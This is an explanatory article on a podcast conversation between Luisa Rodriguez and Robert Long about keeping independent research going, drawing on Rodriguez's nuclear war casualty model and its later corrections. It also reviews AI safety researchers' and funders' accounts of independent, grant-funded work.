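# Luisa Rodriguez and Robert Long on making independent research sustainable and fun

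## The conversation and the nuclear war report behind it

*Luisa and Robert Long on how to make independent research more fun* is a 44-minute podcast episode in which two friends, Luisa Rodriguez and Robert Long, discuss why largely self-directed research is hard to keep going and what has helped them finish and share theirs. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, released it on 14 March 2023 on its second podcast, *80k After Hours*. Long posted the full transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

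Rodriguez and Long recorded the conversation straight after a much longer interview about AI consciousness, *Robert Long on why large language models like GPT (probably) aren't conscious*, which appeared on the same day as Rodriguez, Wiblin and Harris (2023). Long mentions keeping ChatGPT open while he works, so they recorded it no earlier than the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot. In the longer interview he also speaks of "the beginning of the year", so the recording probably dates from early 2023.

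Before Rodriguez studied nuclear war at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, she evaluated the cost-effectiveness of charities and government programmes, including a summer at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to her forum profile. In a 2024 episode from 80,000 Hours, she called her work at Rethink Priorities her first research ever. She then studied whether humanity would recover if a catastrophe caused civilisation to collapse. She did this at the Forethought Foundation, where she was also chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill, according to the 80,000 Hours team page. The interview with Long was her first as a podcast host. She still hosts, and 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists two new episodes under her name for November 2026.

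Long is a philosopher who wrote his doctorate at New York University under David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness. He had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and at the time of the conversation he was a fellow at the Center for AI Safety. A leading AI company had commissioned him to examine whether large language models are conscious. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that some AI systems may realistically become conscious in the near future. Long also founded Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems. When Rodriguez interviewed him again for an 80,000 Hours episode published in March 2026, she disclosed that she is a close friend of his and sits on the Eleos board.

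### How independent the research was

Rodriguez tells Long that their jobs have "very independent research" in common, though neither of them was working strictly alone. Rodriguez had check-ins with a manager, sometimes daily, and was paid to write for a fixed publication date. A co-CEO of Rethink Priorities later mentioned supervising some of her work in a comment on it. Long had a company waiting for his conclusions and co-authors on some of his papers.

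"Independent research" here means research whose direction and pace the researcher mainly sets. In AI safety the phrase often means self-employment on grants, which is harsher. Some of the supports in Rodriguez and Long's stories came with a job, so their advice may not fully apply to people who live on grants.

### Putting numbers on a nuclear war

Long opened by asking how Rodriguez had brought herself to put probabilities on things that seemed unknowable. She said that it had felt horrible. He was asking about Rodriguez (2019), *How many people would be killed as a direct result...*, which estimates the immediate death toll of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and is part of a series for Rethink Priorities. Her main estimate is that, if such a war happened, blast and radiation would kill 51 million people in Russia and the NATO countries, with a 90% interval of 30 to 75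 million. She put the chance of such a war at about 0.38% a year in another part of the series, which is summarised in Rethink Priorities' *Luisa Rodriguez*.

She built the estimate in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet program whose cells can hold probability distributions, which describe how likely each possible value of an unknown quantity is. The program draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the result, repeats this thousands of times and collects the results.

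Rodriguez began with existing counts. She told Long that she had felt so ignorant about nuclear war that even rough calculations taught her something. She asked how many warheads exist, how many people live in the two countries, and how many would die if every warhead fell on a different city. She then assumed that attackers would hit the largest cities first, which raised the estimated death toll, and took figures for smoke from published papers.

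Rodriguez based some inputs in the finished model closely on such facts. The United States had 1,800 warheads deployed, so she used that as the maximum for a first strike on Russia's nuclear forces. In a 2001 study, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, estimated that a strike with 1,289 warheads would kill 8 to 12 million people. She placed most of the probability near 1,289 warheads and extended the distribution down to very few, because little is public about the smaller attack plans.

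Nobody can measure how likely either side is to go on to bomb cities in order to kill civilians, which strategists call countervalue targeting. For inputs like this, Rodriguez started from a uniform distribution, which gives every possible value the same probability, and asked herself whether she believed it. If she did not, she moved some probability towards the values she had reason to favour. The change was often small. Her range for the chance that Russia would attack American cities after a first strike is 7% to 83%. For the United States, the range is 5% to 60%, with more weight at the low end because official American policy rules out deliberate attacks on civilians.

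Rodriguez's estimate of how many warheads would be used in an attack on cities is the best example of her method. She separated a limited attack (1 to 20 detonations), a moderate one (21 to 50) and a full-scale one (51 up to 1,240 for Russia). There are decent reasons to expect restraint. She estimated that the first ten bombs on American cities would kill almost 9 million people, while ten more on the 241st to 250th targets would kill about 11,000, so an attacker soon gains little by continuing. Forecasters with strong track records also gave an 84% chance of fewer than ten detonations if a state launched a nuclear attack, though that question covered all nuclear powers. But the climate scientist Alan Robock thought it unlikely that two countries with huge arsenals would stop after a few bombs, when communications were failing and they expected more missiles. Rodriguez found few arguments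 for anything in between, so her distribution has one peak at the small end and another at the large end.

Long called this shape "bimodal". Rodriguez had not known the term when she drew the curve, and not knowing it had made her feel worse about the whole thing. Long pointed out that she had a reason for the shape, so she had nothing to feel terrible about.

As an invented example of this kind of reweighting, suppose a war could involve up to 1,000 weapons, and we split that range into five equal parts.

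| Weapons used (invented) | Starting guess | After reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–200 | 20% | 35% |
| 201–400 | 20% | 10% |
| 401–600 | 20% | 10% |
| 601–800 | 20% | 10% |
| 801–1,000 | 20% | 35% |

Using the middle of each range, the average is about 500 weapons in both columns, but the chance of the highest range has gone from 20% to 35%. Reporting only the average would hide that change, and much of the concern about nuclear war is about the highest range. Nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, is thought to become catastrophic only above a certain amount of smoke.

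Finally, she published the model along with her reasons. Readers who thought a probability was foolish could change it in the spreadsheet and see the new result. She also ran a more pessimistic case, which assumed attacks on cities and made escalation more likely, and got about 88 million deaths. She told Long that the open model was a great comfort because she had feared being called an idiot for her number, and now she could ask the critic for a better one.

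### When the model itself is wrong

Long said a critic might object that the model has the wrong parts, or that it treats two closely linked things as independent. Changing the inputs would not fix either problem. He said he would most want somebody to double-check the model's structure, and guessed that Rodriguez had had a manager to do that.

Rodriguez replied that her model was made up of concrete empirical questions, and that she had started very simply, with no intuitions. She said that researchers who have a gut feeling that a simple model is misleading should take it seriously and find out why, because that may show how to improve the model. This is sensible advice for getting started, but it helps less with mistakes that don't make the researcher uneasy, and her own model contained a few of those.

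Readers found errors in the series after Rodriguez published it in June 2019, and she published corrections that December in Rethink Priorities' *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war*. The most instructive correction came from a reader, Kit Harris. For attacks on cities, Rodriguez had multiplied the number of warheads in each scenario by the scenario's probability, added the products, and used this single average in the rest of the model. In the invented example above, every modeled war would use about 500 weapons and none would use 900. This made her range of possible death tolls too narrow. Ozzie Gooen helped her change the program to pick a scenario separately for each run, and the estimate of direct deaths rose from 35 million to 38 million.

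With help from Jaime Sevilla, Rodriguez then replaced a crude approximation with a proper formula for deaths per bomb, which brought the figure to 46 million. Next, she dropped the assumption that each city would be hit by only one bomb, which raised the figure to 51 million.

The corrected estimate lies just above the original 90% interval of 23 to 50 million, which supports Long's worry. The interval accounted for uncertainty in her model's inputs, but not for the possibility that she had built the model wrongly.

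The consequences for nuclear winter were larger. Her estimate of the smoke rose from 20 to 30 million tonnes. The chance of passing 50 million tonnes, which she took as the threshold for a severe nuclear winter, rose from just under 1% to about 11%. Three of the errors behind this were typos in formulas. Another change followed an exchange with a reader, Topher Brennan, who argued that military planners can destroy a city without what they would call "targeting civilians", for instance by aiming at the leadership in Moscow. Rodriguez agreed that her smoke estimate had not allowed enough for this, and that she had misread a list of Russian targets, but she did not accept that deliberate attacks on cities were certain. She asked Brennan what probability he would give them, and invited anyone who disagreed to try other values in the model.

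In the revised model, Rodriguez still multiplied the deaths from attacks on cities by the probability of such attacks, rather than having the program decide in each run whether they happen. The headline range of 30 to 75 million is therefore closer to a range for the *expected* toll than to a range of tolls that a war might have. She estimated that a war in which both sides bombed each other's cities would kill 104 million people through those attacks alone. The smoke figures also rest on climate research that critics dispute, and Rethink Priorities warned in the update that the expected harm could shrink substantially if the critics are right.

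The method still has merit. Rodriguez had shown her workings, so readers could find the faults, and they did within about six months. But it works best where there is something to count, as Rodriguez said herself. She is drawn to projects with empirical data because guessing the probability that an argument about consciousness is right "just sounds impossible". Long agreed that uncertainty about the model is far greater in his field, but he still gives numbers. In the longer interview, as Rodriguez and colleagues summarise it, he put the odds that the language models of the time were conscious at well under 1%.

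### Low confidence and high standards

Rodriguez says she has imposter syndrome, which she had written about for 80,000 Hours in April 2022. While she worked on the nuclear model, she kept complaining that she ought to know more mathematics. She does not think Long has quite the same trouble. She tells him that she approaches a question believing she is dumb and knows nothing but could probably learn a little, whereas he believes he is pretty smart and might solve the problem of consciousness in AI. She thinks his confidence is fine but his bar is extremely high.

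Both habits can keep a researcher from publishing. Rodriguez sees any draft as evidence against her, while Long sees any draft as unfinished because it doesn't solve the problem of consciousness. Long still did not want to give up the ambition. He thinks a researcher needs some of the "possibly preposterous" belief that a hard problem may be solvable because nobody has tried it properly. His example was the early effort to work out which charities do the most good. Outsiders took on a very complicated question and expected to do better than others had, yet they published provisional answers and said what would change their minds. Rodriguez named two of them, GiveWell founders Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky. She thought this mix of boldness and modesty was rare and would probably make for a great researcher.

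Long drew from her story the practice of reasoning transparency, which means writing so that readers can see what a conclusion is based on, how sure the author is and what would change it. People usually recommend it for the reader's sake. Long suggested that it may help the writer as much, because explaining the grounds and doubts reminds writers that their job was never to settle the question. He said he knows this, but when he sits down to work out how one might think about a question, he still feels that he must solve it. He half-seriously proposed a poster above the desk as a reminder. He also recalled the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that the best writing points at something interesting in the world and describes it, which leaves the writer less room to wonder how the work reflects on them.

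This is Long's guess about his own mind, prompted by Rodriguez's experience, which only partly supports it. Rodriguez did believe in being open about her reasons, but much of the time she couldn't draw on that belief and was terrified. She needed it once, on the day she had promised to publish, and she hated that day too.

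## Their advice on deadlines, company and motivation

Long told Rodriguez that equanimity and freedom from pride or fear help a lot in research, but that a researcher needs less of them in the right surroundings. Much of the practical advice in the episode is about those surroundings, such as who sees a draft and how early, who asks about it a month later, and which websites are blocked on a working morning. Long and Rodriguez had tried most of this advice themselves, including some of it on each other.

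### Showing people the work early

Above all, Long wants researchers to avoid working for long stretches without contact with other people. Rodriguez had done this many times. She would decide that a draft had to be better before anyone saw it, then spend a year on something that would have turned out quite different, and much better, if she had asked someone about its direction.

Rodriguez gives two examples of delaying sharing her drafts in her 2022 article for 80,000 Hours, *My experience with imposter syndrome*. While researching civilisational collapse for MacAskill's book, she put off showing him drafts for months and went without his comments when they would have helped most. She then held back early drafts of the article itself and spent time perfecting sections that were cut in editing.

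Rodriguez and Long recommend having a friend or manager who names a reader and tells the researcher to send the draft now. Long thinks this may be the most important thing a certain kind of researcher can have, and Rodriguez adds that unfinished sentences don't matter. An anxious writer is a poor judge of whether a draft is ready, so it makes sense to let someone else decide. Another month of polishing doesn't remove the anxiety, because it is about what readers will think.

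Rodriguez's therapist had suggested the same thing for a different reason. They were using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice distorted thoughts and test them. As long as Rodriguez hid her drafts and her long hours, she could explain away any praise. So they set up experiments in which she would share an early outline with her manager, cut needless caveats and say exactly how long her tasks took. Often the reaction she feared never came. But she also asked for criticism, and her manager's criticism of her research ability was substantial. She concluded that she was a good but not phenomenal researcher, and pretty great at project management and data analysis. She told 80,000 Hours readers that she had needed to hear the criticism and that it was "kind of devastating", which hardly comes up in the podcast.

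Long and his co-authors were writing one paper entirely in Zoom calls. He found this extremely fun, and it left him almost no chance to procrastinate or get stuck in his own head. Rodriguez guessed that typing in front of colleagues would be nerve-racking at first, but thought that people who agree to write with you probably already respect your ideas. Long did not claim the method was sustainable or best for every project, and it takes several people's time to write each paragraph.

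By March 2026 Long had gone further. When Rodriguez asked him in the 80,000 Hours interview for his top lesson about doing independent research, he answered "don't do it". He had written "Do not write alone" on the whiteboard next to his desk. He thinks he is temperamentally very badly suited to doing a project alone in a room. He can learn another scheduling tool with great effort, but he can also work with people who are already good at that sort of thing. He said this might involve some grieving over the things you'll never be very good at. He still encouraged people who have to work alone, and referred them to the 2023 episode.

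Rodriguez and Long differ about solitude. Long said that everyone sometimes needs to go off alone and think hard, though he thought work on most important problems involves plenty of that anyway. Rodriguez said she had never needed it. She did better when she could tell her manager what she had done that day and where she was stuck. She wanted her manager to be a "rubber duckie", someone she could explain a problem to in order to think it through, and she sometimes used unwilling housemates instead. Long hoped that chatbots could do some of this, but he thought it would still matter to hear from a human that the ideas were interesting.

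The difference may come partly from the kind of question being researched. Rodriguez could get stuck on one input to her nuclear war model and talk about it the same day. That is harder when a researcher can't yet state the problem. Matuschak (2022), in *Cultivating depth and stillness in research*, describes struggling to find deep, stable concentration for messy problems in design research, where calendars and task managers help only with the least important parts of the work. But Long works on consciousness, also a very messy problem, and he ended up with a warning on his whiteboard against writing alone. Temperament must explain some of the difference too. A half-hour call also leaves most of the day free, so a researcher who needs solitude can still have some company.

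### Good days and bad quarters

Long recommends Cold Turkey, a program that blocks distractions on a computer. He sets it to block everything except Google Docs and puts his phone away, so he has little else to do but write.

This gave Long good days, but his months and quarters were still a mess. He would have five projects going at once, blurring together, and he finished things in the wrong order or at the wrong time. He put this down partly to having many interests, which he also counts as a strength, and partly to having no job that demanded results every quarter. He also kept improving his days because he didn't realise the problem was on a longer timescale. A blocker can keep a person working on the open document, but they still have to decide which document to work on and when to stop.

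Long recruited Rodriguez as what he called his "accountability buddy", someone who checks at agreed times whether a person has done what they said they would do. She asked him what he was finishing that month.

Rodriguez was returning a favour. In 2019, while researching civilisational collapse, she had felt so much like an imposter that she could not type anything. She and Long had a call every day for months, and she set goals with money at stake as a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalises or prevents departing from one's own plan. She thinks she ended up paying Long hundreds of dollars.

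So she must have missed some of her goals even with money at stake. Neither of them said how many she met, how much money she had staked on each, or whether the calls would have worked as well without it. She did finish and publish work on the subject, but during the same project she went months without showing MacAskill her drafts, so the arrangement may have done more to get her to write than to get her to share what she wrote.

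### Deciding that a project is finished

Rodriguez responded to Long's high bar by setting a delivery date. She reasoned that, from the outside, it makes sense to share the result of six to twelve months of work with the public or whoever commissioned it. They would treat that date as the end and wrap up what they could before then. She called Long's usual goal of solving the whole problem ridiculous, since he could have worked on it for years when there were other exciting projects to do.

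Rodriguez once held Long to a deadline he tried to move. Long had said he needed to share something in two weeks. A week later he said he would not manage it and would share it in another two weeks. Rodriguez told him he had to share it the following week, as he had promised. They talked through the reasons for the original date, he still agreed with them, and he sent it.

Rodriguez hadn't told Long anything new. They had the same conversation many times, and he said he could have written the advice down himself. He needed somebody to say, "You're doing it again." A person can know the advice and keep failing to follow it because each delay is short and seems reasonable. Suppose a researcher asks every two weeks whether the draft would be better after two more weeks. The answer is nearly always yes, so after a year the researcher has delayed 26 times and shared nothing. A friend who remembers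 the original date can object to the delay without asking whether more time would improve the draft.

Another reason Long didn't act on what he knew was that he had been measuring himself against the few people who somehow don't need deadlines, someone to check in on them, regular feedback or breaks. He realised this after a friend asked him what researchers in general need and he reeled off that same list.

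The six-to-twelve-month rule is flawed because it is based only on time, regardless of the quality of the work. It suited Long because Rodriguez had good reason to think his standards were too high, but it would lead a careless researcher to release bad work.

Rodriguez's nuclear war series is a test of this, because she kept to its fixed publication date even though she felt she could have worked on it for years more. That feeling was mostly imposter syndrome, as a friend would have told her, but the series also contained errors that she later corrected for Rethink Priorities, including those that had made a severe nuclear winter look far too unlikely.

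The case can support either side. Rodriguez might never have found the errors in another year of working alone, and readers helped to find them once the work was public. But anyone who relied on the nuclear winter estimate in the meantime was using one that was more than ten times too low. Rodriguez suffered too, because she took the criticism as proof that close readers would always find her out. Where mistakes could do serious harm, it seems better to set the deadline for sending the draft to a few critical readers, and to publish later. This would not catch every error, since several people had already given Rodriguez guidance and feedback on the project.

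### Tired, lonely or on the wrong question

Long also warned against using these techniques to stay on a question one doesn't care about. Sometimes a researcher feels bad because nobody has seen the work for months, or because of too little sleep or an iron deficiency, and fixing the problem makes them feel better. But someone who consistently feels bad doing the work may fundamentally not care about it, and in that case Long thinks they shouldn't be doing it. In the past, he had mistakenly tried a different note-taking app, or a different length of Pomodoro (a timed stretch of work followed by a break), when he couldn't focus because the subject didn't matter to him. *Why Productivity Systems Don’t Stick* is a similar account by someone who spent more than a decade trying planners, apps, coaches and retreats. Each new system worked for days, weeks or months and then lapsed.

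A researcher should therefore check the easily fixed causes first and see whether the bad feeling returns. Even if several fixes fail, that is weak evidence that the researcher doesn't care about the question. Long said he cared about consciousness in AI but struggled with that work anyway. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that people who need lots of little tricks should look for a bigger change that makes the tricks unnecessary, which for him was having co-authors. So the same misery can come from the choice of question or from how the researcher works on it. One way to find out which would be to work on the question in good company for a few weeks. If it is still dull, the question is probably the problem.

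Rodriguez made her mistake earlier, when she was choosing what to work on. Through effective altruism she had learned that people can give away a good part of their salary and stay roughly as happy, and she came to believe that she could change much else about herself in the same way. She thought she could talk herself into finding a topic interesting if it was important enough. She had read careers advice that recommended treating personal fit as one consideration, but she decided it would be better to ignore fit altogether and was willing to suffer for it.

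Rodriguez had expected to be able to change certain feelings, but she told Long, "It turns out, I think I just literally cannot." Her work had always been interesting, but part of her wanted work that drew on things she naturally enjoyed, and that part "apparently just demands to be heard eventually". She thinks this is one reason she changed jobs so often, and that it probably reduced the good she did, though she called that a confusing question. Imposter syndrome was another feeling she had expected to be able to change. She had written in 2022 that she had mostly overcome it, but now she sounded less sure how much of it would go away.

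Long's rule of thumb is that doing something unappealing should feel like a "negotiated decision" between the parts of a person, or conflicting motives, that want to do it and those that don't. For example, a researcher might dread a long literature review. She could tell herself that only the impact matters, not her boredom, which is how Rodriguez says she made decisions for years. Or she could admit that the review will be boring, ask herself why it still seems worth doing, and perhaps change the plan so that a colleague reads half the papers. If she is still just as reluctant, she has learned something about the project. Long pointed out that some people find certain motives too painful to acknowledge, so they can't negotiate in this way.

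Long had used CBT in helpful ways, but also to make his rational side dominate the rest of him. Some writers reject self-coercion altogether. Every's *Non-Self-Coercive Productivity* proposes "non-self-coercion" as a new standard because whenever the inner critic wins, another part of the person loses, and that part may have been guarding against overwork or tasks of little value. Long thought there had to be a balance, and that people he had seen on Twitter were probably wrong to believe one should never do anything that looks like self-coercion. But he would be very wary of anything that feels like locking away a core part of oneself.

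He didn't argue for this middle position at any length, but the rest of his advice depends on it. A blocker, a lost stake and a friend who refuses a postponement are all ways to force one's later self to do something. They seem acceptable because the person agreed to them beforehand, for reasons that still look good on review. The person's feelings at the time are a poorer guide, as Rodriguez found on the day she published.

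### People without such a friend

Long wondered whether all this was mainly a problem with him. Rodriguez thought it was nearly universal. She guessed that fewer than 10% of the people she knows would decide to write something for the Effective Altruism Forum and finish it as quickly as they think they should, then said that almost no one does.

This is an impression, and her acquaintances are an unusual sample. Friends who are stuck are also more likely to bring it up with her than friends who finished on time. The guess is about writing people take on by themselves, so it is weak evidence about salaried researchers with a manager. *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week*, a 2025 notice about a roughly yearly Forum event for publishing unfinished posts, mentions that many readers have drafts in a Google Drive, but nobody has counted how many other posts went up on time. Counting would be difficult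 in any case. Estimates of how common imposter syndrome is, for example, ranged from 9% to 82% depending on the measure and the cutoff, according to a meta-analysis of 62 studies cited in Rodriguez's article for 80,000 Hours.

A bigger problem is that both speakers had help. Rodriguez had a manager and a friend who would talk to her every day for months, and Long had Rodriguez and willing co-authors. They also used several tactics at once, so even they can't say which one got them unstuck. Their stories are not much of a guide to how someone using the blocker and the deadlines would fare without such a friend.

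Long has published on his Substack newsletter twice a month for well over a year. He kept to that schedule by setting up a market on the prediction site Manifold, where people could bet on whether he would. The organiser of the Forum event offered an online co-writing session and suggested that people who wanted company at other times post a note asking for it.

Mentors are harder to replace. In 2026 Long told 80,000 Hours that he was heartbroken by how many talented people his organisation had no time to supervise. He advised them to write to people anyway, saying it wouldn't harm their careers if he was too busy for a call.

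## What other independent researchers and grantmakers report

Unlike Rodriguez and Long, many people who work alone on AI safety have no manager or client. They live on grants, and nobody assigns them a question. Some have described this on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of them also publish their research, and their funders have given their views on the arrangement.

### Finding a question

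John Wentworth (2021) gives the most enthusiastic account in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He was 29, set his own agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. To him, "independent" meant self-employed, and in practice also having no standard agenda to follow. He saw this as an advantage because alignment had no agreed methods. If nobody knows the right way to frame a problem, he argued, the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of existing organisations.

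In return, they have to explain a lot. Wentworth quoted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the field from its foundations. Alignment researchers likewise had to explain why a problem mattered and why certain tools might work, because their readers shared few of their assumptions. Rodriguez and Long recommend that anxious writers share work early, which Wentworth also saw as the way for newcomers to get funding. His main funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made many small grants to individual researchers. Summarizing what Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had told him, Wentworth said that successful applicants usually had an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or good writing online. He expected most newcomers to need the online writing.

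Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was to have no idea what the field's main obstacles were. His remedy came from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and later asked why they were working on something else. Wentworth wanted newcomers to name the most important problems in alignment and say how they would solve them. He guessed that a large majority of those who could give clear answers got funding.

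Long and Rodriguez talked about whether a researcher cares about a question, but much less about how to tell whether the question is a good one, and their tactics would also help someone finish a useless project.

Hamming's questions could also discourage someone with Rodriguez's doubts. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth's post that he had started out "absolutely" aiming for minor contributions. In March 2019 he took up alignment as a hobby, alongside a full-time job and children, and hoped to become good enough to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about different ones in his free time for about a year, then applied to the LTFF, which rejected him but told him what was missing. The application circulated, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. He told readers who had a touch of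 imposter syndrome not to let Wentworth put them off.

Wentworth started with something like Long's ambition and Byrnes with something like Rodriguez's modesty, and both ended up doing the work full-time. Neither temperament seems to be required, but we can't tell from two people who succeeded which one gives better odds.

### The project that keeps shrinking

Marius Hobbhahn was more cautious in *Some advice on independent research* (2022). He had done independent research alongside his PhD for about a year and enjoyed it, but worried that others would have a bad time and give up. He found it somewhat paradoxical that existing institutions often want to hire people who can set an agenda, carry it out and correct their own mistakes, while people who can't do this yet are unlikely to do good research alone. He still thought independence made sense in several cases, such as for a PhD student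 working on AI safety on the side or a researcher whose topic no organisation was pursuing.

He then guessed at how a typical grant project goes. Someone writes a plausible proposal, gets the money and makes some progress. They hit obstacles and reduce the scope. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so they narrow it to one part. By then the grant is nearly over, so they write up what they have and publish it. Readers are kind about it, but the researcher is disappointed and moves on to other things.

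This person met a deadline, so Rodriguez's fixed delivery date would not have prevented the disappointing post; the problem was the plan. Hobbhahn therefore advised getting feedback before starting the work, by writing two or three pages on the project's goal, how it would do any good, its steps and how it relates to existing research. A more senior person can then say whether the project is worth doing and whether one person can do it. This feedback comes even earlier than the first draft that Rodriguez and Long want people to share, when a bad plan is easier to fix.

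On other points he agreed with Rodriguez and Long. He recommended looking for collaborators, for motivation and to catch mistakes, and he thought joining a research programme was almost surely better than working alone. He also advised committing from the start to publishing something, even if it only reports that nothing worked. This is a milder commitment than a deadline agreed with a friend who will object if it slips, and it probably works less well for people who know they procrastinate.

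Hobbhahn also gave a rule for quitting, which matters more for people without a supervisor to tell them to stop. He suggested asking how likely further exploration is to change the final decision about a project, and dropping the project immediately if a change is unlikely. An accountability partner who only asks whether the work got done could make quitting harder, so it would help if the partner also asked now and then whether the project was still worth finishing.

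He also found that people who asked him about independent research often realised during the conversation that they wanted to learn and reproduce existing work. Originality is the wrong standard for them, and failing to meet it is weak evidence about their ability.

### Three recent accounts

Those accounts are now history, from a smaller field with fewer funders. The more recent ones describe some of the same difficulties.

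boristhebrave (2025), in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, wrote up projects from a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. Some of the sabbatical's research had produced useful results. In other projects the author had "failed fast, and moved on", and published those that still had something to say, mostly negative results. This is close to what Hobbhahn recommended. It is probably easier on a sabbatical than for someone whose next grant depends on the results of the last one.

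In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes compared his 2024 research to zipping down a street and his 2025 research to wading waist-deep through mud. He had moved from working out how parts of the brain function to applying that knowledge to the alignment problem. This was harder and less immediately satisfying, but he thought the value lay there. To keep his spirits up, he made a list of things he had learned since 2024.

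Long warned that someone who consistently feels bad doing the work may not care about the question. Byrnes's year suggests that the cause could also be a hard question and slow progress. His list is a sensible response because it records learning that hasn't yet become a paper, and he could keep it without anyone's help.

The third account, *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, is more discouraging. Its author, who had a background in policy and international relations, was coming to the end of a contract and had often heard that it is better to start a useful project than to keep applying for jobs. The author looked through project lists from fellowship programmes, wrote to the researchers behind them, and eventually chose a question about AI and biosecurity governance. After defining the scope and mapping the regulations, the author learned that someone at an organisation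 linked to effective altruism was already working on nearly the same topic.

The author had been talking to experts throughout, much as Rodriguez and Long would advise, but none could warn of the other work because it wasn't public. Early feedback can show that a plan is weak, but it can reveal a duplicate only if a reader happens to know about it. The author thought salaried researchers have an advantage because they hear about unpublished work through their institutions and conferences. One proposed remedy was for anyone who takes a question from a public list to leave a dated comment there, so the next person can ask whether the work is still going on.

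Aaron Scher, who was reading applications for AI governance research jobs, replied that overlap matters less than people fear. He looked for relevant work done well, and wouldn't count it much against an applicant if others released similar work at the same time. He also thought that separate teams working on the same question often improve the overall result. The author answered that they had finished only the preparation, so they had nothing distinct to publish. Both points seem right. A researcher who already has a draft loses much less when someone else publishes first, which is a reason to choose small projects.

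Scher also qualified the advice to share early. When junior people asked him about a project idea, they had usually spent less than half an hour on it, and it was usually too vague to judge. He tentatively suggested spending a couple of hours on an idea first, including looking at the literature and writing a detailed plan. Rodriguez had said that unfinished sentences don't matter, but she was thinking of a friend or manager, who, unlike a busy stranger, knows the project and has a reason to read a messy draft.

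### Paying for it

A self-employed researcher needs funding before advice about drafts is useful. Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. He spent part of that year trying other things, and guessed that someone with his background who already knew what they wanted would need only a few months to get a grant. Byrnes avoided the gap by keeping his job until he had a grant, but found combining the job with research exhausting.

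Getting one grant didn't make research sustainable either. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, the blogger rmoehn described giving up after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He'd had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, and he called funding the main requirement because it enables everything else. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, was already an established researcher when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed his team. He spent much of his research time in the first half of that year on the discussions that led to the closure, and later on applying for grants and looking for jobs. He had secured nothing when he wrote, and decided to mostly stop worrying about it so he could think about research again.

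An accountability partner can't fix this, and a deadline may even do harm if the researcher meets it by putting off the next funding application until the money has run out.

### A career or a stage

Funders have disagreed for years about whether people should do independent research for long. In a December 2020 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund what happened to independent researchers when their grants ended. Adam Gleave replied that the fund would renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and independence was still the best option for them. But most grants to individuals were for one-off projects or career changes, so he didn't expect most to be renewed.

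Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently. Before funding someone to do it for the long term, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. He was happy to pay for a "bridge", a period in which someone who wasn't quite ready to be hired could build a portfolio. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people is painful, whereas a fund can pay for six months of work and see how it goes. He said some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives in academia and were keener on independent work.

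Linda Linsefors objected that there weren't enough jobs. Entry-level positions in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was not a strong sign that someone couldn't have done well. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed about the competition, but preferred to help organisations grow because they provide structure and mentors. He said he could change his mind if independent researchers formed flourishing communities.

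Linsefors replied that there was already a "proof of concept", since the people who founded the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors. This proves that people can succeed without such mentors, but not how often they do, because we wouldn't have heard of those who tried and failed. The founders also stopped working alone. Linsefors described an organisation as a crystallised collaboration of people who used to be independent, which fits Gleave's idea of a stage.

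Hobbhahn went through such a stage himself. By 2023 he had founded Apollo Research, and in *There should be more AI safety orgs* he called independent research "a temporary solution for a small subset of people". He thought almost nobody with a family or work experience would take the risk, and that most people work better and have more fun in a team. In his experience women were more reluctant than men, though he said this was only anecdotal.

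He admitted that he was biased, having just started an organisation, but his hiring round gave him a reason to doubt the paradox he had described a year earlier. Many more applicants met a reasonable bar than Apollo could hire. He guessed that the field had somewhere between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, based on his impressions of several hiring rounds and training programmes. If that is even roughly right, being unable to find a job was poor evidence that someone lacked the skill to work alone.

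Nobody in this argument had good data. Researchers who quit rarely write about it, so posts like rmoehn's are unusual, and the people who found independence pleasant and productive had the most reason to recommend it. The fund's managers saw a wider range of people, but only those who applied. They told donors in the same Long-Term Future Fund session that many grants were too small to be worth evaluating in detail. They looked closely at past work mainly when someone asked for more money. So Gleave's doubt was an informed impression, made without comparing grantees to similar people who had taken jobs.

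A useful survey would follow independent and employed researchers and compare what they publish, what they earn and how long they stay. Nobody seems to have published one for AI safety. Even in such a survey, a difference in output might reflect whom employers chose to hire more than how the jobs affected their work.

Judging by these accounts, independent research seems most promising for someone who can already judge which questions matter, has income for longer than the project should take, and has a reason not to join an organisation. For most others, it looks better as a trial with an end date.

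### Who still funds individuals

The LTFF, which paid Wentworth, is closing. Its last head, Caleb Parikh, announced this on the EA Forum on 11 August 2026. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million according to EA Funds, which housed it. The average grant, including those to organisations, was roughly $42,000.

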